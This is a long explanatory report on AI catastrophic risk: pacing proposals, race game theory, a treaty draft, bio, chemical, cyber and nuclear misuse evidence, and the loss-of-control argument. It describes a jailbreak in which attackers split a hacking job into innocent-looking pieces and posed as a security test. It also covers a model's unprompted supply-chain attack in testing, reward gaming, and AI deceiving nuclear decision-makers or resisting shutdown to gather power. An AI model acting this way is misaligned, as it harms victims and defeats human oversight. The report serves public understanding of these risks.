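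Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies should give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so they can check how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Banking regulators already place supervisors inside some banks similarly. Second, companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments should try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

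Amodei believes companies could greatly reduce the danger if they used an extra year or two well. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, but this makes his third step harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

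Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him, but not all on the same measures. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Sam Altman backed the plan and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, doubted that research would slow but thought that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities would do little about Amodei's first concern, because companies use AI to build its successors before any public release.

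Altman soon set out his own position, reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He fears loss of control, but also that one company or person could use a very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, before any large round of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman wanted companies to start adopting such measures without waiting for legislation.

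By 30 November 2026 the two companies had moved apart on who should decide. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its terms:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
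- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.
- No company could pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and suggests no values.

Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that a superintelligence could escape human control even if its developers had aligned it perfectly, because people could no longer understand it. They therefore want limits on how far AI may surpass people, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control to it, and ask other companies to make the same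 commitment.

Altman and Brockman would measure progress mainly by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Their first threshold would depend on whether developers can still monitor their models. Brockman said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that monitoring is becoming harder. Developers currently read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down.

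Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal has no initial limit, verifier or penalty. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay below a perplexity threshold while its models became much more capable.

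### Why people who fear AI still build it

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years of pre-training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", but gave a different explanation for each. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they didn't expect anyone else to act responsibly and concluded that they had to get there first. Coxon wants American companies to agree on a pace, and thinks preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models.

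Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the company's importance. He said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, but he worried that the pressure to win would eventually force people to skip steps in oversight. His testimony is better evidence of the incentives inside AI companies than of any particular misconduct.

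Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He considers the risk from present models low but fears what recursive self-improvement might produce. He nevertheless stayed at Anthropic, which he believes is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

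In the November essay, Amodei defends building AI. He argues that the odds of it going well depend on how carefully people build it. He also says a responsible company can lead others to act more responsibly, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading accelerates the whole field.

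Amodei also thinks that a pause would let authoritarian states build AI first and would delay great benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how he would notice if he were wrong. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party took part, since the argument about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

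Musk has indicated that he takes part in building superintelligence because others would build it without him, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe the developers as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off.

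### The race argument

The argument is that the leading developer gains revenue, talent and influence over how others use the technology. Careful work takes time, so a developer that slows down risks losing the lead to one that doesn't. Slowing down also protects it only partly, because a catastrophe caused by a competitor would still harm everyone. Each developer therefore has a reason to race, even if all would prefer that nobody did.

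The table shows two developers, A and B, with illustrative numbers, not estimates. The prize is worth 100, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If both behave the same way, they split the prize equally. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pace themselves, 20% if one races and 30% if both race. A developer's score is its share of the prize multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so one that races alone scores 90 × 0.8 = 72.

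| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 45, B 45 | A 8, B 72 |
| **A races** | A 72, B 8 | A 35, B 35 |

A scores 27 more by racing, whether B holds back (72 instead of 45) or races (35 instead of 8). The same is true for B, so both race and score 35 each, although each would have scored 45 if both had held back.

In the table, the only loss from a catastrophe is the prize. A might also count the deaths and destruction as a separate loss. Because racing adds ten percentage points to the risk, A does better by pacing itself, whatever B does, if it values that loss at more than 270, or 2.7 times the whole prize. Anyone who thinks extinction is at stake should value it far higher, so on these numbers the race would end if both sides really feared extinction.

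A may not hold back if it believes that its own restraint would change little. If B is racing anyway and A would add only one percentage point to the risk by joining in, the loss has to exceed 3,000 before A holds back. If A believes that it is the more careful developer and that its presence makes a catastrophe less likely, fear of a catastrophe becomes a reason to race. Coxon attributes roughly this view to his former colleagues. He disagrees with them about how much difference one careful company makes, which nobody has measured.

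A penalty above 27 would also remove the incentive to race if every violation were caught, but if inspectors caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed 54. Embedded evaluators would make detection more likely but would not impose a penalty. Repeated rounds also discourage cheating. If A breaks an agreement, it gains 27 once but loses 10 in every later round in which B races in response, so three such rounds outweigh the gain. This deterrent disappears if the first lead could be permanent, which many people fear from recursive self-improvement.

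Publishing progress, as OpenAI proposes to do with its perplexity figures, lets developers check whether others are keeping an agreement. But in a 2016 model of a race between AI developers, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that danger can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind may cut safety work to catch up.

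Real races have more than two entrants, and governments reason much as companies do. According to Alberto, Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, in which case the United States would have less to lose by slowing down.

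### Banning superintelligence

Campaigners for a ban do not trust companies to manage this race by themselves. The Future of Life Institute called for a ban in its 2025 statement, and ControlAI, a campaign group in London, makes a similar case to legislators. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, demonstrates outside AI companies. It wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general models until developers know how to make them safe.

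Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the most pessimistic case, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Developers train a model but cannot write its goals into it, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to differ from ours. It might then kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. On this view, Amodei's extra year or two would be far too short.

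A ban on superintelligence is hard to apply because developers cannot reliably predict what a larger training run will produce. A government that banned only the finished system might act too late, so it and every other government would have to stop some of the work that leads to it.

### A verified international halt

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. A halt of this kind could last for decades. They think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify it, so a government would not have to share Yudkowsky's near-certainty to sign. The treaty limits the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, a rough measure of the training run's scale. Its main terms are as follows:

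- The United States and China would lead an executive council, which could admit other states.
- Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither.
- Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.
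- Governments would restrict research that advances general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.
- Members would answer violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with other means of disrupting a project, which could include sabotage or force.

Scher and colleagues argue that verification is feasible because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. Intelligence agencies would trace the existing chips, and inspectors would visit the sites where they run. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. In terms of the payoff table, inspections raise the chance of catching a cheat, and sanctions are the penalty.

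The research restrictions are the most contentious term. Scher and colleagues say they dislike them but consider them necessary, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. Without limits on research, a fixed ceiling on computation would soon allow models that it was meant to prevent. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed limit. At that rate of improvement, a developer could have matched it within the limit by about the spring of 2026.

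Such a treaty would give governments new powers to track computers and watch researchers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is distant or impossible would see only the surveillance and the lost benefits.

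Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for a full treaty does not exist, and propose to build up to it in stages, beginning with transparency measures. The draft is meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research. If governments wait until such systems exist, they warn, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive inspections. A year later, Amodei was already asking for one control on use, the waiting period before a new model may help to build its successor.

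## Could AI help people carry out attacks that kill or disrupt on a mass scale?

Campaigners for pauses and treaties mostly fear that people will lose control of AI, but someone could also deliberately use an obedient AI system to cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, describes these as the two broad paths that worry experts. Warnings about deliberate misuse concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and nuclear war. Researchers have run a large laboratory experiment relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and hackers have already used AI in cyberattacks. There is little evidence on nuclear war beyond the analysis of hypothetical scenarios.

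### Biological weapons and the value of practical skill

A germ that spreads from person to person can reach far more people than its makers could reach directly, so a small group might in principle cause a catastrophe. It would need information, materials and practical skill. A language model can most obviously help with information, by gathering scattered findings, explaining them to a beginner and suggesting why an experiment failed. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models.

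A high score on such questions does not show that a model makes anyone more dangerous, so researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do harm beyond what other available tools allow. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. The usual measure is the success rate of people who have the AI system divided by the success rate of similar people who have only the internet.

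Many biologists doubt that text can help a beginner much, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue that the term groups together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. They think learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They consider inexperience a weak defence because they think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

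They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that amateurs work in community laboratories and at home. This shows that ordinary people can learn the skills. It is weaker evidence about someone working alone, since most of those graduates had teachers to correct them and equipment already set up for them.

### A trial with 153 beginners

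The best direct evidence on uplift comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial conducted in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

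The participants spent eight weeks working on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours before they were assigned to groups, in using language models. They had to find their own instructions and pick the right supplies from a stock that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

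The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that AI would roughly double the success rate, and specialists and experienced forecasters expected about the same increase.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks: rate assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three central tasks: rate forecast by specialists and forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
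| All three central tasks: actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, one of the three: actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference was only one person, which is well within chance. It did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, though even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap in the cell-growing task was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and was statistically significant.

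Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could moderately reduce the chance of success, have no effect or more than double it. They estimate a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. AI users also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

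Between the second and eighth weeks, participants using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

One of the researchers, writing for METR, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The result should reassure anyone who took the models' exam scores as a measure of danger. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

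The trial also measured how the average beginner performed, but an attack would depend on someone unusually able and persistent. Nine of the 153 participants completed the central tasks within eight weeks, five of them without any AI. Untrained people can therefore sometimes do work that many assume is beyond them. The participants' success does not show that they could have built a weapon, because each had a fully equipped laboratory, supplies and separate tasks that somebody else had laid out.

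Even a small proportional increase in the chance of an attack can matter if the attack would kill enough people. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people were one in a thousand, the average toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, and multiplying that chance by 1.4 would add 400. Nobody knows the real starting risk, and a ratio measured on separate laboratory tasks may not apply to a whole attack, which also requires obtaining materials and avoiding the police.

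### Why later models may do better

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

A reanalysis published in November suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on choosing the right components from a list, a step that requires no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as succeeding at this step, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made it look as though poor manual skill had stopped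 the other 44.

The notebooks show that many participants ordered the right components along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues count only 29 people who entered the manual stage with a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the earlier count. Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% an upper limit on the success rate, because the 29 may have been the more careful participants. The others might not have done as well even with a correct plan.

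They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with badly worded questions. If so, a new trial could well find more uplift. Testing that prediction would mean repeating the experiment with people in a laboratory, which is slow. The earlier trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, so that companies can check their quicker tests against the results. This could work for a model that a company runs on its own servers, since the company can tighten the safeguards later, but the results would come too late for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

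### What the developers report

Companies cannot wait a year for a trial before each release, so they set capability thresholds and decide from faster tests whether a model may have reached them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is at the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help novices make known threats. It is at the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process on its own. Companies may act before they have proof that a model is dangerous, as several did when they added safeguards in 2025.

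In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", who have more skill and money than the beginners in the trial. The trial, which also used older models, does not contradict this. Anthropic judged, however, that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's own threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Nobody outside the company can easily check that judgement, and companies have an interest both in selling a model and in making it seem powerful.

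Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, also thinks that organisations with laboratories and trained staff are the more immediate danger. She says AI amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which the beginners in the trial often failed to do. No comparable trial has tested experts. Such a trial would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

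The known cases of suspected misuse are ambiguous. In September Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in countries it did not name tried to use its Claude chatbot for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. In one, they were planning experiments to help a bird flu virus adapt to mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so the purpose cannot be inferred from the request alone. Anthropic found it more suspicious that some users looked for ways around its restrictions after Claude had refused. In India, police investigated a doctor and others over an alleged plot to make ricin, a deadly toxin. The suspects had consulted chatbots, but Digi24 notes that it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

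Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, has warned that AI could make it easier for terrorists to obtain biological weapons, or even generate unknown pathogens. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has, on its own, started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or done the experiments.

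### Chemical weapons and specialised design tools

Besides chatbots, weapon-makers could use the specialised models with which biologists and chemists work, which learn from molecules or genetic sequences and propose new ones. A drug-discovery model that can avoid poisonous compounds has, in effect, learnt what makes a compound poisonous. Researchers reversed the purpose of one such system and obtained 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

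However, the experiment produced only a list of molecules, and an attacker would still have to make one, keep it stable and spread it. States have long had chemical weapons that work, so a lack of candidate molecules probably isn't what stops most attackers. A chemical agent doesn't multiply or spread from person to person as a virus can, so killing on the largest scale would require enormous quantities.

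Biological design tools may matter more. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genetic sequences to compose complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working viruses. These viruses infect a common gut bacterium, not people. The research did not solve the further problems of designing a virus that is dangerous to people and predicting how it would spread.

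Relatively small models can do this work if their training data are good enough. A limit on computing power like the one Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty could therefore miss them, because it works only if dangerous models need a lot of computing power.

The American research organisation RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop weapons, so it favours several layers: restricting access to the most capable tools, screening orders for materials, detecting misuse, and deterring or responding to attacks. If one layer fails, the others can still protect people, and screening orders works even against someone whose AI model has no safeguards. MIT Technology Review reports that many scientists think the existing precautions are sufficient. The British government seems to disagree, as it has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of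 public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is also meant to speed up the development of medicines and vaccines, which would help in natural epidemics too.

### Cyberattacks

Unlike a biological attack, an intrusion happens entirely on computers, so an AI agent can carry out the steps itself as well as advise a person. It can search software for flaws, write code that exploits them, try stolen passwords and move from one machine to the next. It can also attack many targets at once, while a criminal group is limited by its number of skilled people. The fear is that attackers could disable hospitals, power grids, water systems or banks on a scale that until now only a few states could attempt.

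The evidence of real use is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations. In the best-known case, Anthropic said in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them.

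The hackers divided the work into innocent-looking pieces and told the model that it was helping with a security test. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Outside specialists complained that the company had released too little technical detail for them to check its figures. The case shows that AI can do much of the work of an intrusion, but the purpose was espionage, so it is not evidence that anyone can cause mass disruption with AI.

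OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. On 1 September it declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level. Its 2025 framework defines that level as the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The company limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. The rating therefore describes what the model could do for someone who got past those restrictions.

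The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined a version of Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a simulation, the model carried out a supply-chain attack without being asked to, tampering with software that the victims would install themselves. It did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in September. The result is an imperfect measure of skill, because a model may be capable of an attack that it doesn't attempt. A person who deliberately directed Astra at such a target could succeed more often, or less often if the target had an alert security team.

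In autumn 2026 the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England warned about the danger to the financial system. Banks depend on one another for payments and often buy software from the same suppliers, so an attack on one supplier can stop many of them at once. Customers who cannot access their money may also lose confidence in banks that were not attacked.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

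Defenders can use the same AI models, and they have some advantages. A software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing a product, while an attacker may have to work without the code. When the company fixes a flaw, it can send the correction to every customer. If AI makes flaws easy to find, developers might eventually remove most of the serious ones, and software would be safer than it is now.

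But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, and a fix protects nobody until customers install it. Hospitals and factories often run old equipment that they cannot easily update or switch off, and a small water company may have no security staff. An AI system that could turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack within hours would let attackers exploit this delay. AI might therefore help attackers more in the first years, even if it helps defenders more in the long run.

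The balance could also shift suddenly, because a fairly small gain in reliability at each step of an intrusion can make occasional success routine. An intrusion is a chain of steps, and failure at any of them can end it. A system that succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time gets through all ten in about 35% of attempts. At 99% per step, it gets through all ten in about 90% of attempts.

The same calculation helps a defender who can monitor the network. If monitoring has only a 20% chance of catching an intruder at each step, about 11% of intruders get through all ten undetected. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, which is often not true in practice. Good monitoring can therefore compensate for unfixed flaws, if someone responds to the alarms.

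Restricted releases such as Astra's are meant to give defenders a head start. How much this helps depends on whether they use the time and how soon a rival releases a similar model without restrictions. The danger Dario Amodei warns of, a swarm of agents taking over the internet, also depends on whether defenders act in time.

It is doubtful that any cyberattack could be catastrophic in the stricter sense. No attack so far has come close to affecting a tenth of humanity, and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is a more plausible result than hundreds of millions of deaths. A long failure of electricity and water across a large country could kill many people, but an attacker would have to keep the systems down while engineers worked to restore them, in some cases by operating equipment by hand.

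### Nuclear war and the RAND study

Weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people already exist, and AI might make their use more likely. Armed forces are beginning to adopt AI, and the book chapter *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor* calls for more research on how it interacts with technologies as destructive as nuclear weapons.

The most detailed attempt to work this out is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by looking for one, using three means of destruction that people often regard as existential risks. They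 asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they counted nothing short of complete extinction.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the researchers on three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI system could deceive the people who decide, either with propaganda that persuades them a strike is necessary or with false technical data, such as signals of an incoming attack. Or it could gain unauthorised control through computer networks, if safeguards had weakened. A ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, one of the examples on the Red Lines campaign's website, would block only the first route, since AI could still deceive the people who hold that authority.

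| Means | What it would require | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A part in launch decisions, successful deception of leaders, or unauthorised control of weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | The ability to create pathogens and spread them worldwide, then to reach and kill isolated survivors | Extinction cannot be ruled out |
| Malicious geoengineering | Mass production of extremely potent greenhouse gases, hidden from international monitoring | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

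The conclusion that some people would probably survive a nuclear war and could rebuild the population rests on physical limits. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if all of them exploded, the blasts would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and widely scattered. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the atmosphere than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. A death toll far below extinction would still be a catastrophe by Grey and Segerie's definition, so the conclusion is no reason to worry less about AI in nuclear command.

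Similarly, a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Communities would also isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so an attacker would have to hunt down the survivors. Geoengineering comes closest to refuting the hypothesis, because gases far more potent than carbon dioxide exist and could make the whole planet too hot to live on. But people could do this without AI, and the researchers could not say how AI would be decisive.

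In all three scenarios an AI system would need the same four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons, factories or robots;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have died.

The last capability would be especially hard to achieve at present, because data centres need electricity, spare parts and engineers. A human group that used AI as a tool would not need the AI to survive the attack, but it would have to want its own members to die along with everyone else. Vermeer's team found that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but thought that somebody might plausibly build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to.

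RAND's hypothesis sets a demanding standard, because a scenario can be likely enough to worry about without being conclusive. The study assigns no probabilities. It covers only three means of destruction and treats them mainly one at a time, although the researchers acknowledge that an attacker might combine them. A pathogen would not have to be so lethal if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where people had survived. If only scattered groups remained, the next natural disaster might also kill them.

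Vermeer opposes halting AI development as a precaution, because people care about the benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He instead favors reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic monitoring, all of which would help whether or not AI was involved. He also supports AI safety research.

The study's focus on killing everyone leaves out an easier route. Conquerors have usually taken over countries by killing a small part of the population and convincing the rest that resistance was useless. A group with very capable AI, or an AI system acting for itself, might do the same. Once nobody could resist, it would no longer have to act quickly or in secret.

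## Could people lose control of AI systems?

People could lose control of AI systems without anyone choosing to do harm, unlike when someone uses AI to make a weapon or break into a bank. In this scenario, developers build AI agents to do useful work, the agents pursue something nobody intended, and by the time people object they can no longer switch the agents off. Until recently, the argument for worrying about this was almost entirely theoretical. In 2026, agents in several tests broke into real companies' computers, and those incidents support some steps of the argument much better than others.

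### The argument in four steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the argument one of its standard forms. Its core is as follows:

1. AI systems will become better than people at making plans and carrying them out.
2. Training will not reliably give these systems the aims that their developers intend.
3. A system with almost any aim will achieve more if it stays switched on and controls more resources, so systems with the wrong aims will tend to resist shutdown and gather power.
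4. People will be unable to stop enough of these systems, or one that is capable enough.

Carlsmith's full version of the argument, reproduced in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), also claims that there will be strong incentives to build such systems and that losing power to them would be an existential catastrophe. The conclusion depends on every step being true, so the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. Someone who thinks each of the four steps above is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the conclusion at about 41%. At 50% a step, it is about 6%. People who differ only moderately on each step can therefore disagree widely about the danger.

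### Planning ability and unintended aims

AI systems' growing ability to carry out long tasks is well documented. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. METR has since warned that its tasks are too short to measure the strongest models reliably.

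But these are mostly software tasks with a clear measure of success, and nobody is working against the model. A system could finish a long programming job and still be poor at outwitting a security service. The claim that AI will become better than people at planning in general is still an extrapolation, though from an unusually steep trend.

Researchers have also shown many times that training can produce the wrong aims. Developers cannot write down everything they value, so they reward a measurable proxy, and a system can score well on the proxy alone, which is known as specification gaming. In one of Thorstad's examples, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns an aim that merely coincided with the intended one during training. An agent trained to open chests with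 keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, and when keys were plentiful, it ignored the chests.

These are toy systems with trivial aims. *Institutional AI* (2026), drawing on an earlier review, rates the evidence as strong for specification gaming and growing for goal misgeneralisation, but reports no clear example of a system that fully and intentionally seeks power. It says this is probably because current systems are not yet sophisticated enough. That may be so, but the lack of examples could also mean that the theory is wrong.

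### Why almost any aim might favour power

The claim in step 3, called instrumental convergence, is that very different final aims tend to lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. One example is Russell's worry that a machine with a fixed objective will resist being switched off.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of this mathematically. They modelled an agent that moves between states, collects a reward in each and follows the plan with the highest total. They defined the power of a state s as

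Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V\* is the total reward from the best plan starting there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite. A state has power if an agent starting there can do well under many different rewards.

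A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent that cares mainly about the long run can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two states, A or B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six different orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four. If the room had nine states, shutdown would get the highest reward in only one-tenth of the possible orders. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that states that leave more options open have at least as much power under most ways of distributing the rewards, and that moving to them tends to be the best choice. They conjectured that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

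### A philosopher's objections

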